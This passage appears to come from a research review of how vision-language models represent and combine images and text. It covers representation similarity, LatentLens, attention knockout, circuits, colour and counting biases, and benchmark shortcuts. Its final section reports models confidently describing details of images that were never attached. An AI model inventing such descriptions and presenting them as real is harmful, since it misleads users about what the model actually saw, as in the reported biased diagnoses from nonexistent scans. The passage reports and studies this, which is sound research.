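In *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, He, Trott and Khosla (2025) used a different method and found more support for a shared representation. They fitted a linear map to predict one model's vectors from the other's, then tested it on new images and captions. Prediction worked best in the middle and late layers of both models. Turning the photographs grey or rotating them by 15 degrees made little difference, but removing the objects or the background made prediction clearly worse. When people chose between two images generated for the same text, the one they preferred also matched the text better in this test.

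He and colleagues take this as evidence that the models share fine distinctions of meaning. Their results are compatible with the low neighbour scores, because a fitted map can use only the information that two models share, while the neighbour score counts every difference that affects which items are closest. Averaging the vectors of several captions for the same image also improved prediction, up to about ten captions. Averaging probably reduces the effect of each caption's particular wording and choice of details.

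### Prompts to "see" and "hear"

A text-only model can also write the richer description itself. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) gave Qwen3-32B captions and asked it to imagine seeing or hearing what each one described. The model continued each caption for 128 tokens. The researchers averaged its internal states over those tokens and compared the resulting vectors with those of DINOv2 and of BEATs, an encoder trained only on sounds.

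The neighbour score rose when the model wrote a continuation, even if the prompt didn't mention the senses. A prompt to "see" raised the score further with DINOv2 and lowered it with BEATs, and a prompt to "hear" did the reverse. The prompts did not have this effect when the model only read the caption, so the change depends on the text the model adds to its own context.

One caption was just "Nasi goreng Pattaya", the name of a dish. When the model wasn't prompted to see, it wrote about where the dish comes from, and the nearest captions included a skink species from Sri Lanka and a cultural centre in South Korea. When it was prompted to see, it described fried rice, an omelette and toppings, and the nearest captions were about other food.

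The improvement depends on sensory details that suit the scene. Adding ten random visual words to each caption lowered the score with DINOv2, as did rewriting the continuations in neutral language with the events unchanged. Qwen3 must have learned from text which details suit a scene.

The practical gain was small. When the 14-billion-parameter version answered questions about images from captions alone, asking it to imagine the scene raised its score from 64.8 to 67.1. The comparisons also used ten neighbours among about 1,000 items, which tests only coarse similarity by the standard of Koepke and colleagues. The prompt makes the model use visual knowledge it already has, but it cannot supply details of a particular photograph that the caption leaves out.

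### Directions that change the output

All of these tests compare the vectors that models compute for images and captions. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) instead compares how changing those vectors affects a model's output.

They use the *Jacobian lens*. For a given layer and word, it finds the direction in which a small push to the internal state most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, at the current position or later. The push has different effects in different texts, so the lens uses an average over many of them. If $J_\ell$ is the matrix that describes how a small change at layer $\ell$ affects the final layer on average, and $u_t$ is the row for word $t$ in the unembedding matrix, the word's direction is

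$$v_t = J_\ell^{\top} u_t$$

Unlike the logit lens, which skips the later layers, the Jacobian lens takes their average effect into account.

Murphy and Brostow first compared 23 language models from five families. For each model, they calculated which words have similar directions, then compared the results across models using a version of CKA corrected for the bias described above. The similarity between models from different families rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 at 87% of the way through the layers. Shuffling the words gave a similarity of 0.002, and the unembedding matrices alone gave 0.64. This comparison did not include image-trained models.

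If two models arrange words in the same shape but along different axes, a rotation can turn one arrangement into the other without changing lengths or angles. Murphy and Brostow fitted such a rotation on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others. They checked whether pushing a model along a direction rotated from another model had the same side effects as using the model's own direction. For example, pushing a model towards "dog" should also make "puppy" more likely than "carburetor". The correlation between the two sets of side effects was 0.78 in the middle layers and 0.72 in late ones. An unrestricted linear map, which can also stretch and shear, did only slightly better, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.78.

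The researchers then added directions from language models to the vectors for image patches in Qwen3-VL-2B. One test image showed two photographs of dogs side by side. The researchers took the direction for "elephant" minus the direction for "dog" from the text-only Llama-3.1-8B, rotated it, and added it to the vectors for the patches on the left. Qwen3-VL then identified an elephant on the left and still a dog on the right. Across 24 pairs of objects and four language models, such changes worked in 92% of tests, although the rotation had been fitted on other words. On unrelated photographs, the same kind of change produced the new object only 38% of the time, so it did not simply force the model to output a word.

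Qwen3-VL learned from images and text together, which could explain the match. Murphy and Brostow therefore also tested 19 image classifiers that had never received text and had learned to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 numbered classes. They fitted a rotation on the names of nearly 600 classes and tested it on 120 others.

| Direction moved | Increase in the target's score | Increase with the receiving model's own direction | Share |
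|---|---|---|---|
| From language model to classifier | 3.10 | 13.5 | 23% |
| From classifier to language model | 3.11 | 15.7 | 20% |

The scores are logarithmic, so an increase of 3.1 multiplies the odds of the target by about 20. All 437 combinations of a classifier and a language model showed a positive effect in both directions. But about two-thirds of the increase in the classifiers also went to closely related classes. The target gained more than any of its close relatives in 47% of tests, compared with 29% expected by chance.

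These results concern categories, so they are compatible with the weak fine-grained agreement between image and text models. The Jacobian lens gives each word one direction, averaged over many contexts, while the neighbour score depends on which individual photographs and captions are closest. Two models can both represent elephants as more like rhinos than trains and still differ on which of a million elephant photographs are most alike. Even for categories, the transfer to classifiers was partial and often failed to separate closely related ones.

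The classifiers' training also relied partly on language. People had chosen and named the 1,000 classes, so the networks learned to sort photographs by distinctions that already existed in words. DINOv2, which learns without classes and was the main image model in the tests by Koepke and colleagues, showed no such match. Its directions agreed less with those of language models (0.140) than the directions of a network with random layers did (0.174).

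The choice of measure affects the result even when comparing language models with each other. Usama and Chang compared internal states on reasoning problems and found a CKA of 0.875 before the layer where a probe could first predict whether the answer would be correct, and 0.274 after it. But Murphy and Brostow found that the directions for words become more similar in deeper layers. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes that studies of the hypothesis reach conflicting conclusions about the same models because they use different criteria.

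### Why partial similarity could arise

Huh and colleagues predict complete agreement because they assume that every image has exactly one phrase. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) makes a similar simplifying assumption and proves convergence for networks that learn by predicting the representation of one view of something from another view. The proof requires that the same states of the world count as matching in each modality. According to the paper, next-token prediction resembles a poor choice of views because it makes a network use part of its vector for details specific to text, which no rotation can match to images. *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (2026) disputed the theorem the following month.

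In *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain partial similarity between representations without assuming that all the information is shared. They start from the idea that data have several levels. For example, the sentence "The river broke its lower bank" and its French translation describe the same event with different words and grammar.

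One study used pairs of artificial languages. A sentence starts as a single symbol, which expands into two symbols, then four, eight and finally sixteen. The two languages in a pair use the same rules for the upper expansions but different rules and symbols for the lower ones. The best way to predict the next token is to work upwards from the tokens so far to the hidden symbols above them, then back down to the next token. If successive layers of a network carry out these steps, the middle layers should be the most similar across languages, because they hold the shared upper symbols.

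Transformers trained on these languages showed this pattern, as did separate transformers that each learned only one. The more levels two languages shared, the more similar the models became. The similarity was never complete, because predicting the next token still requires the lower symbols. The theory also predicts that representations of translations should look more similar after subtracting from each layer what a linear map can predict from the previous layer. Doshi and colleagues confirmed this in pretrained language models.

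They suggest that images and captions work in the same way, but they did not train any image models and leave encoders like DINOv2 for future work. If the analogy holds, it would explain much of what Koepke and colleagues found. A photograph and its caption would share the upper levels, such as a flood in the countryside, but the ripples would be only in the photograph and the choice of words only in the caption.

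Doshi and colleagues also distinguish representations in which items have the same neighbours from representations that use the same coordinates. A single model trained on two of their artificial languages came to represent shared content along the same axes in both when enough of its training sentences mixed the two. An image encoder and a language model trained separately have no such mixed examples. Even where items have the same neighbours in both models, a connector still has to learn how one model's axes correspond to the other's.

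## How image and text vectors are combined inside the model

Suppose a user gives LLaVA-1.5 the photograph of the flooded river and asks "What is standing in the water?" The model receives 576 visual tokens followed by the question tokens, and predicts the first word of its answer, perhaps "fence", from the vector at the last position. Information about the fence can reach this vector only through attention, either directly from the image positions or through the question tokens.

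### What the visual tokens contain

Researchers have often tried to interpret a visual token by finding the word it most resembles, usually with the embedding matrix or the logit lens. Krojer and colleagues argue that neither provides a natural comparison.

A visual token already reflects the rest of the image, so it is more like a word in the middle of a sentence than a row of the embedding matrix, which contains no context. Many words also have no row of their own. The tokeniser splits "belfry" into "b", "elf" and "ry", none of which describes a bell tower. The logit lens gives next-token predictions instead, such as "potato" for a patch showing the printed word "couch".

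Krojer and colleagues' method, LatentLens, compares visual tokens with words in context. They ran nearly three million short descriptions of image regions through each language model and saved the vectors of the words at eight layers, with up to 20 examples of each vocabulary token. For a visual token $h$, the method calculates the cosine similarity with every saved vector $r$:

$$\cos(h, r) = \frac{h \cdot r}{\lVert h \rVert\, \lVert r \rVert}$$

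The method returns the five most similar words from any layer, along with their sentences. The nearest match for a patch on a tower might be "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks". The researchers checked 50 examples by hand and found that the words before the match improved the description in 64% of them and were misleading in 8%.

With this method, 68% of visual tokens were interpretable on average across 15 models, far more than with older methods. For nine of the models, the researchers trained only a connector between a frozen encoder and a frozen language model. In most of these nine, between 60% and 85% of visual tokens were interpretable at every layer. The other six were finished models from various developers, with averages ranging from 86% for Molmo-7B-D down to 33–35% for Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B.

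The size of the reference set explains only part of the advantage. On three of the models, LatentLens still reached 58% with a thousandth of the saved vectors, compared with 72% with the full set.

The connector's training task strongly affects how many visual tokens are interpretable. When Krojer and colleagues trained a connector only to help the model answer "top" or "bottom" to questions about an object's position, the share of interpretable tokens fell from 72% to 38%. Visual tokens therefore resemble words partly because developers train connectors on captioning.

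### How far to trust the judge

GPT-5 decided which tokens counted as interpretable. It received the five words and the image, with a red box around the patch and its neighbours. A token counted if at least one word was related to the image. The word could name something in the box, name something elsewhere in the picture, or describe an associated idea such as "peaceful". About two-thirds to three-quarters of the matching words named something in the box.

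The researchers labelled 1,020 cases themselves, and GPT-5 gave the same label in 84.4% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement. This is good agreement, but it shows only that GPT-5 applied the researchers' standard, which is lenient. The 38% for the connector trained on "top" and "bottom" came largely from generic words like "upper", "background" and "outside". After only 100 steps of training, when a connector has learned almost nothing, about 12% of tokens passed.

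The comparison between the three methods is more reliable than the 68% figure because the same judge applied the same rule to all three. However, the descriptions in the reference set all came from images, which may favour LatentLens over methods that search a general vocabulary. Krojer and colleagues did not test whether the matches affect the model's output.

### Whether visual tokens match text at once or gradually

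LatentLens can match a visual token with a word's vector from any layer, and the matches for early visual tokens tend to come from the middle of the model. With OLMo-7B as the language model and SigLIP as the encoder, most matches for visual tokens at the input came from layer 8. With Qwen2-7B and SigLIP, the best matches for visual tokens at every depth came from layer 16. Krojer and colleagues call this pattern the *Mid-Layer Leap* and also found it in all six finished models.

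Their explanation is that the encoder and connector have already done the processing that a language model's early layers do for text. In the frozen language models, a word's vector often had a similarity below 0.4 with its own embedding by layer 4, because the model had added context. For visual tokens, this similarity often stayed above 0.8 until the middle layers.

Venhoff and colleagues came to a seemingly opposite conclusion, since their sparse autoencoders described visual tokens well only from about layer 18 of 26. They measured how badly the autoencoder for each layer rebuilt the $N$ visual tokens:

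$$E_l = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert h_i^l - \text{SAE}_l(h_i^l) \rVert^2$$

They also counted how many features the autoencoder needed and asked GPT-4o whether descriptions of the three most active features matched the image. All three measures stopped changing much at about the same depth. The researchers take this depth as the point where visual tokens are fully expressed in language features.

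The autoencoder and LatentLens measurements are compatible. If an early visual token resembles text from a middle layer, an autoencoder trained on early text should describe it badly, as Venhoff and colleagues found. An autoencoder also has to reconstruct the whole vector, while LatentLens only finds the nearest word. In two of Krojer and colleagues' models, the similarities with the nearest word at layer 16 clustered around 0.15–0.2 and 0.35–0.4. A similarity of 0.4 means that the word's direction accounts for 16% of the vector's squared length (0.4² = 0.16), so most of a visual token's vector can lie in other directions even when its nearest word fits.

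Vector length may also matter. In Krojer and colleagues' models, visual tokens were often 10 to 100 times as long as text vectors. Length affects the squared error $E_l$ but not cosine similarity.

The two studies define a match with language differently. Visual tokens point towards suitable words from the start, but the model's text features describe them well only later. A direct test would apply an autoencoder from a middle layer to visual tokens from the first layer, which neither study did. The depths also differ. The Mid-Layer Leap mostly leads to layers 8 to 16 in models with around 30 layers, while Venhoff and colleagues' curves settle more than two-thirds of the way through a smaller model.

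### Image vectors and text vectors in separate regions

Image vectors can carry the same information as text vectors and still lie far from them. In a simple example, each vector has four numbers. The first is large for images, the second is large for text, the third represents dogs and the fourth represents cats.

| Input | Vector |
|---|---|
| Picture of a dog | (10, 0, 1, 0) |
| Picture of a cat | (10, 0, 0, 1) |
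| The word "dog" | (0, 10, 1, 0) |
| The word "cat" | (0, 10, 0, 1) |

The two pictures have a cosine similarity of 100/101, or 0.99, while the picture of the dog and the word "dog" have a similarity of only 1/101, or 0.01. But an attention head whose weights ignore the first two numbers would treat the picture of the dog and the word "dog" alike. A search restricted to words would also match the picture to "dog", since its similarity with "cat" is exactly 0. This is how LatentLens can find fitting words for image vectors that are not very similar to any text vector.

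*The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2024) measured the separation between image and text vectors in six vision-language models, using 10,000 images and captions. In LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a successor of LLaVA-1.5, the median similarity between image and text vectors rose from 0.2 in the first layers to 0.5 in the last. In Chameleon it stayed below 0.10 in every layer, and in Emu3 it fell from 0.2 to about 0. Every cluster of nearby vectors in Chameleon and Emu3 contained only images or only text, while clusters in LLaVA's late layers contained both.

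Models like LLaVA mix image and text vectors unevenly. *When Vision Becomes Text* (2026) found that in a 32-layer model, most visual tokens moved closer to the directions along which text vectors vary, but a few stayed apart even in deep layers. Those few may hold visual information that the text vectors lack.

Image and text vectors were most clearly separated in Chameleon and Emu3, even though these models, unlike LLaVA, learned from text and images together from the beginning.

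### When the question takes in the image

At each layer, the question's tokens can draw information from the visual tokens through attention. In *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*, Palacios, Basile and colleagues (2026) tested at which layers this matters. They copied the visual tokens unchanged past a range of layers and stopped the text from attending to them in those layers. They scored the results on a scale where 1 is the intact model and 0 is the model without the image.

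LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B and InternVL2-8B all stayed above 0.9 when the first six layers were skipped in this way. Skipping a range of five layers did the most damage around layer 8 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, layer 16 in LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B and layer 12 in InternVL2-8B. By contrast, skipping a few early layers for text reduced performance on language tasks almost to chance. These results support Krojer and colleagues' explanation that visual tokens need little of the early processing that words need.

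The researchers also tested separately how the model processes the image and how it transfers image information to the text. They used *attention knockout*, which sets chosen attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax, so that those attention weights become zero and the remaining weights grow to keep the total at one. In LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B, blocking attention from text to image in layers 6 to 12 had no effect, but skipping the processing of visual tokens in those layers greatly reduced performance. The model seems to process the image in these layers before passing information from it to the question's tokens.

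Other studies mostly agree that image information transfers to text in only a few layers. *ViCA* (2026) blocked attention from text to image at every layer and measured a 53.8% drop in performance across nine benchmarks. Allowing that attention only at layers 0, 1, 7 to 11 and 14 limited the drop to 6.5%.

The role of the first layers is less clear. *ViCA* found that image attention changed the text vectors most at layers 0 and 1, and concluded that visual information enters early. *VisiPruner* (2025) reports no meaningful transfer in the shallow layers, where the last position seems to represent the task. For a question starting "How many cars", for example, the logit lens gave "number" at layer 10. The evidence for an important early transfer is weak, because a large change in a vector may not carry useful information and *ViCA* did not test the early layers separately from the middle ones.

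### Two routes to the last position

Information about the fence could reach the last position directly from the image, or it could first pass to words such as "standing" and "water". Earlier studies disagreed about the route. According to *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026), Neo and colleagues found a direct route for recognising objects, while Zhang and colleagues found that the information always passed through the question first. Both studies used attention knockout.

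Salazar and colleagues used activation patching on Qwen3-VL-4B. They ran the same question with two images that had different answers, such as a photograph and its mirror image. They kept the first image's visual tokens but replaced the question tokens' vectors, at every layer, with those from the run on the second image. If the model then gives the second image's answer, the last position gets the image information from the question tokens. The table shows how often the answer matched the second image.

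| Task | Drawings of coloured shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Name an object | 0% | 3% |
| Say where one object is relative to another | 98% | 91% |
| Say where an object is in the image | 0% | 90% |

Qwen3-VL therefore used the direct route to name objects and the route through the question's words to relate two objects. The route for a single object's position depended on the images. Salazar and colleagues suggest that in a crowded photograph the model may first have to find the object. When the prompt listed possible answers, the model also sent information about an object's identity through the text.

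These routes can replace each other. When the researchers blocked the direct route, the information passed through the question's words instead, and the models still performed the task. Attention knockout alone would therefore make the direct route seem unimportant. This is a stronger form of the self-repair described in the first section, and it probably explains much of the earlier disagreement. The results of Palacios and colleagues and *ViCA* also call for caution, because layers that seem unnecessary under knockout may still be used in the intact model.

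### Where the answer forms

Palacios and colleagues also tracked the vector at the last position, using multiple-choice questions about images, each with ten options. They shuffled the letters, so that "dog" was option A for one picture and option B for another. They then checked whether pictures with similar vectors at the last position showed the same kind of thing.

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, this agreement rose to 0.9 at layer 12 and later fell below 0.4 as the vectors regrouped by the letter of the correct answer. On other multiple-choice tests, a linear probe could predict the answer as accurately as the full model from about layer 14, while the logit lens could do so only in later layers. The model appears to identify the content in its middle layers and convert it into the required output in later ones.

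*How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) describes a similar change in LLaVA-1.5-7B. It separates information about the answer that only the visual side provides from information that only the language side provides. The visual part declined with depth, while the language part rose sharply near the final layers. This fits the idea that visual information reaches the answer through the question's words, but it fits less well with Salazar and colleagues' results on naming objects, where replacing the visual tokens changed the answer even at late layers.

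### Transfer through a single position

In LLaVA, the text can attend to hundreds of visual tokens. Serra and colleagues found that Chameleon and Emu3 send most of the image information to the text through one position, the special token that marks the end of the image. Because this token comes after all the image positions, it can collect information from the entire image through attention.

In Chameleon-7B, the end-of-image marker received 40% to 50% of the attention that text gave to the image part of the prompt between layers 2 and 6, and at least 15% in the second half of the model. The last image token received 66% to 86% in the middle and late layers, but its vectors contained almost no information about what the picture showed. The evidence is that pictures of the same kind of animal did not have similar vectors at that token, though they often did at the end-of-image marker. A large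 share of attention is therefore poor evidence that a position supplies useful information.

Attention knockout gave better evidence. The table shows question-answering and captioning scores when the text could not attend to the marker, and when it could attend to the marker but not to the image tokens. The two tasks are scored differently, so scores are comparable only within the same task.

| Model and task | Intact | Marker blocked | Image tokens blocked |
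|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B, questions | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Chameleon-7B, captions | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Emu3, questions | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Emu3, captions | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, questions | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, captions | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

In Chameleon, blocking the single marker position did more damage than blocking all the image tokens. Emu3 showed the same pattern for captions but not for questions, so the marker is less dominant there than the paper's title suggests. In LLaVA, blocking the marker had little effect. LLaVA's score of 0.00 on questions is suspiciously low, because a model guessing without an image gets some right. The knockout probably disrupted the model in other ways besides removing the image.

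Activation patching avoids some of this problem. The researchers took the marker's vector from a picture of one animal and inserted it while the model processed a picture of another. The model favoured the first animal in about 90% of cases in Chameleon and 75% in Emu3. The swap had no measurable effect in LLaVA.

Serra and colleagues suggest three causes for the single-position transfer: training from scratch on both modalities, generating images as well as text, and image codes that describe local appearance. Generating images is not enough to produce the effect, because Janus and VILA-U also do so, yet information in them spreads over many positions, as in LLaVA. Their developers started from pretrained language models. The other two causes are hard to separate because they occur together in Chameleon and Emu3, the only models with the single-position transfer.

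The architecture does not require a model to work this way. After further training with the marker blocked, Emu3 used other positions instead, and blocking the marker did much less harm.

### Separate circuits for the same task

A vision-language model can often do the same task with an image or with text, such as counting the bananas in a picture or in a list of words. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) investigated whether models use the same components for both. They studied Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B on five tasks: counting, arithmetic, the order of objects, facts about people and landmarks, and the mood of a scene.

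A *circuit* is a small set of attention heads and feed-forward neurons that is enough to perform a task. To test one, the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with values from a prompt with a different answer. If $D$ is how much the model prefers the right answer to the other one, the circuit's *faithfulness* is

$$F = \frac{D_{\text{circuit}} - D_{\text{none}}}{D_{\text{full}} - D_{\text{none}}}$$

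where $D_{\text{none}}$ is the preference when all components have been replaced. A circuit that preserves the model's full preference scores 1. The researchers used the smallest circuits that scored above 0.8, which contained on average 7% of the components for text and 15% for images.

They divided each circuit into three parts, made up of the components that work at the data positions (the picture or the list), the question positions, and the last position. They then measured the overlap between the text and image circuits, on a scale where 0 is the overlap of random circuits and 1 is complete overlap. They also swapped each part between the two circuits.

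| Part of the circuit | Overlap between text and image | Effect of exchanging it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | about 0 | Faithfulness fell to the level of random components |
| Question | 0.12 | Faithfulness stayed high |
| Last position | 0.38 | Faithfulness stayed high |

At the token positions of the question, the model mostly uses different components for pictures than for lists, even though the question is almost the same. Yet the components found with pictures also work for lists, and vice versa, so they seem to be partly redundant. Only the components that process the picture or list itself cannot be swapped between the two.

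All three models did better with text in most of these tasks, and Nikankin and colleagues suspected that useful visual information arrives too late. For each visual token, they found the most similar vector in the matching text at the same layer. The average similarity rose slowly and became high only in later layers. By then, the question tokens have already received the information they use from the image. Attention at layer 10 can only use the vectors that exist at layer 10, so it can't benefit from improvements to the visual tokens at layer 20.

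They tested this with *back-patching*. They ran the model once and saved the visual tokens from a layer in its second half. In a second run, they inserted them into a layer in the first half:

$$h_i^{\text{early}} \leftarrow h_i^{\text{late}} \quad \text{for every image position } i$$

Without any change to the weights, accuracy on images rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points, which closed about 32% of the gap between images and text.

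The developers of Qwen2-VL also trained its language model on images, and the similarity between a visual token and its original vector fell from 0.96 to 0.10 over the layers. Back-patching therefore gives the early layers vectors that are very different from the ones they normally receive. It would make little difference in Krojer and colleagues' frozen language models, where visual tokens hardly changed on their way through the model.

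The improvement could also come from the extra computation, since back-patching sends the visual tokens through some layers twice. Nikankin and colleagues therefore tried back-patching with text too, and the gains were smaller in about 79% of cases. This supports their explanation, but not conclusively, because accuracy on text was already higher and had less room to improve. The reported gains are also for the best pair of layers in each case, so the average gain from an arbitrary pair would be lower.

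### From a picture of Mars to the word "Mars"

Nikankin and colleagues identified which components matter, but not what each one represents. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) identified what components represent in Gemma-3-4B for individual prompts. One prompt was a picture of Mars with the words "This is the planet", which the model completed with "Mars".

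They first trained a *transcoder* for each feed-forward block. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but instead of rebuilding its own input, it predicts the output of the block from a small number of active features. At any position, at most 48 features of each transcoder were active. The researchers then replaced the feed-forward blocks with the transcoders and calculated how strongly each feature influenced later ones:

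$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activity of the earlier feature, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the effect of each unit of that activity on the later feature in this prompt. For example, if a feature for planets has an activity of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature for Mars, it contributes 2 to the Mars feature. The researchers followed the largest contributions from the visual tokens to the predicted word and grouped similar features by hand.

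In the Mars prompt, the visual tokens activated a general feature for pictures of planets. That feature led to more specific features for Mars's appearance, then to a feature that responded to both pictures of Mars and the word "Mars". This last feature made the largest contribution to the output. Features combining appearance and meaning generally appeared only from about layer 20 of 34.

To test this path, Yang and colleagues traced the circuit for a picture of Earth with the same words. Then, using the picture of Mars again, they suppressed the visual features for Mars in the middle layers and activated the ones they had found for Earth. The later features and the predicted word changed to ones related to Earth. The visual features therefore influenced the answer, at least in the version of the model with transcoders, which only approximate the original blocks.

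The picture of Mars also activated features for rockets and space shuttles, although it showed neither. The researchers describe this association as purely visual, but it could have come from text, since Gemma 3 also learned from many sentences that mention planets and spacecraft together.

The analysis covers one model and a few prompts, and the depth at which the model combines image and text seems to vary even among those prompts. When the researchers gave the model a picture of an unfinished sum, visual tokens activated a feature for the numbers 0 to 5 in the lower layers, much earlier than the combined feature for Mars.

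## What happens when an image contradicts stored knowledge

When a vision-language model receives a picture of a blue strawberry and the question "What color is this strawberry?", its answer depends on both the visual tokens and the model's weights. The visual tokens contain information about the blue surface. The weights make "red" likely whatever the picture shows, because the model was trained on many examples of red strawberries.

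Bayes' rule describes how an ideal reasoner would combine the two sources:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{blue} \mid \text{image})}{P(\text{red} \mid \text{image})} = \log \frac{P(\text{image} \mid \text{blue})}{P(\text{image} \mid \text{red})} + \log \frac{P(\text{blue})}{P(\text{red})}$$

The last term is the *prior*, which reflects how common the two colours are before anyone looks at the picture. If red strawberries are 1,000 times as common as blue ones, the answer should be "blue" only when a blue strawberry is more than 1,000 times as likely as a red one to produce that picture. A sharp photograph easily provides that much evidence, but a dark or blurred one may not.

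Ordinary photographs cannot show which source a model relies on, because both lead to "red". Researchers therefore alter the pictures.

### Recoloured objects

In *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025), Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues changed the hue of 575 everyday objects but kept their texture and shading. They asked three models, each with about 7 billion parameters, either "What color is this strawberry?" or "What color are most strawberries?" For a blue strawberry, the right answer is blue to the first question and red to the second.

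| Model | "This", altered picture | "Most", altered picture | "Most", ordinary picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next | 82% | 38% | 84% |
| Qwen2-VL | 84% | 47% | 87% |
| Janus-Pro | 83% | 43% | 85% |

The models described the altered objects well, and when they made errors, they usually confused similar shades, such as gold and orange. They did much worse when asked about strawberries in general, because the image influenced them too much and they often gave the colour it showed.

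Golovanevsky and colleagues used the logit lens to follow the two answers through the layers. When LLaVA-Next was shown a blue strawberry and asked the "most" question, its probability for "red" rose in the middle and late layers, and "blue" overtook it in the final ones. The researchers conclude that models start from the remembered colour and switch to the visible one in mid-to-late layers. Their counts support this mainly for LLaVA-Next, where the leading answer changed at least once for 58% of the colour pictures. It changed for only 25% in Qwen2-VL and 11% in Janus-Pro, and Janus-Pro's changes were more often towards the remembered colour.

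They also tried to control which answer the model gives. At the last position, they subtracted the vector for the "most" question from the vector for the "this" question, with the same altered picture, and averaged the differences over many pictures:

$$S^l = \frac{1}{D} \sum_{i=1}^{D} \left( h_i^{l,\text{this}} - h_i^{l,\text{most}} \right)$$

Adding the vector $S^l$ at a few layers changed the remembered colour to the visible one in 90% to 94% of cases. The best layers were 16 to 19 in LLaVA-Next, 18 to 21 in Qwen2-VL and 17 to 20 in Janus-Pro, which all have around 30 layers. Subtracting the vector changed the visible colour to the remembered one in only 46% to 57% of cases. In LLaVA-Next, adding the vector also increased attention to the image far more than changing the question did, so the vector seems to work partly by bringing in more visual information.

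### Extra legs and stripes

Counting tasks give nearly the opposite result. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) added a leg to pictures of animals, a stripe to the Adidas logo and a row to a Sudoku grid, among other changes. They asked five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

The models averaged 17.05% accuracy on the altered pictures, and 75.70% of their answers matched the usual count or another answer the researchers had predicted. For animals' legs, accuracy was 2.12%, although people could count them almost perfectly after two seconds. The overall average includes optical illusions with yes-or-no questions, on which the models scored about 50%, which is chance level. Without the illusions, the average falls to 11.4%.

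All five models scored 100% on the unaltered pictures, but this is weak evidence that they can count, because memory alone gives the right answers. Moondream-2B, a small model trained explicitly to count, got 74% of the leg questions right, while GPT-5 got 5%. Moondream-2B's score is better evidence that the extra legs are visible at this resolution.

The difference between colour and counting may come from how much of the picture supports each answer. A blue strawberry shows its colour in many patches, while a fifth leg fills only a few, and the model has to separate it from four similar legs. Neither study tested this explanation directly, but Vo and colleagues found that removing the background raised accuracy to 38.14% and cut the share of predicted wrong answers by more than half.

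Newer models still have this problem. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 554 pairs of ordinary and altered pictures made for the study. The models' average accuracy fell from 91.6% on ordinary pictures to 49.5% on altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%. In 77% of their errors on altered pictures, the models gave the usual count. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on ordinary pictures (96.9%) but only 47.5% on altered ones, below the open models Gemma-4-31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8-27B (62.1%).

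These scores come from four-option multiple-choice questions, but average accuracy on altered pictures was similar (46.8%) when models had to supply the number themselves. Models gave the usual count much more often when a part was missing (64–67%) than when there was an extra one (22–36%). In the main test, models answered without written reasoning, so the results don't show what the strongest 2026 models can do when they reason at length. In four open models, reasoning added just 3.8 points.

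The effect also depends on the subject. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 was right about 85.1% of altered industrial images, 31.5% of medical ones and 15.1% of those that required counting.

### Questions about a missing image

If a user asks about a picture but forgets to attach it, the model has only the question and its stored knowledge. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 200 such questions. On average, the models confidently described details of the nonexistent picture more than 60% of the time. When given the extra instructions that developers commonly use in benchmarks, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

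Four models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their accuracy on six well-known benchmarks when the images were removed. On MMMU-Pro, for example, which covers academic subjects, GPT-5.1 scored 76.0% with images and 47.9% without, keeping 63% of its score.

Part of that comes from lucky guesses, which the calculation does not exclude. MMMU-Pro's questions have four options, so random guessing gives 25%. Counting only accuracy above 25%, GPT-5.1 kept (47.9 − 25)/(76.0 − 25), or 45%, which is still a lot for a test of visual understanding.

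Some questions can be answered without the image, from their wording or from patterns across the whole benchmark. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on the questions of a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the leading multimodal models tested and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average. A model can therefore do well on such a benchmark without being able to process X-rays.

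GPT-5.1 did worse when it was told that the image was missing and asked to guess. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model answering as if it had an image uses hidden cues that it doesn't use when guessing. That is possible, but they did not examine the model's internal state, and the instruction to guess may have changed its answers for other reasons.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) suggests that models invent descriptions because their training data never include questions with missing images. The models don't learn to notice that an image is missing, so they describe the kind that usually accompanies such a question. People tend to photograph and ask about unusual things, so the invented image is likely to show something unusual too. This fits the medical results in *Mirage*, where Gemini 3 Pro's diagnoses from nonexistent scans and skin photographs were heavily biased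 towards disease.

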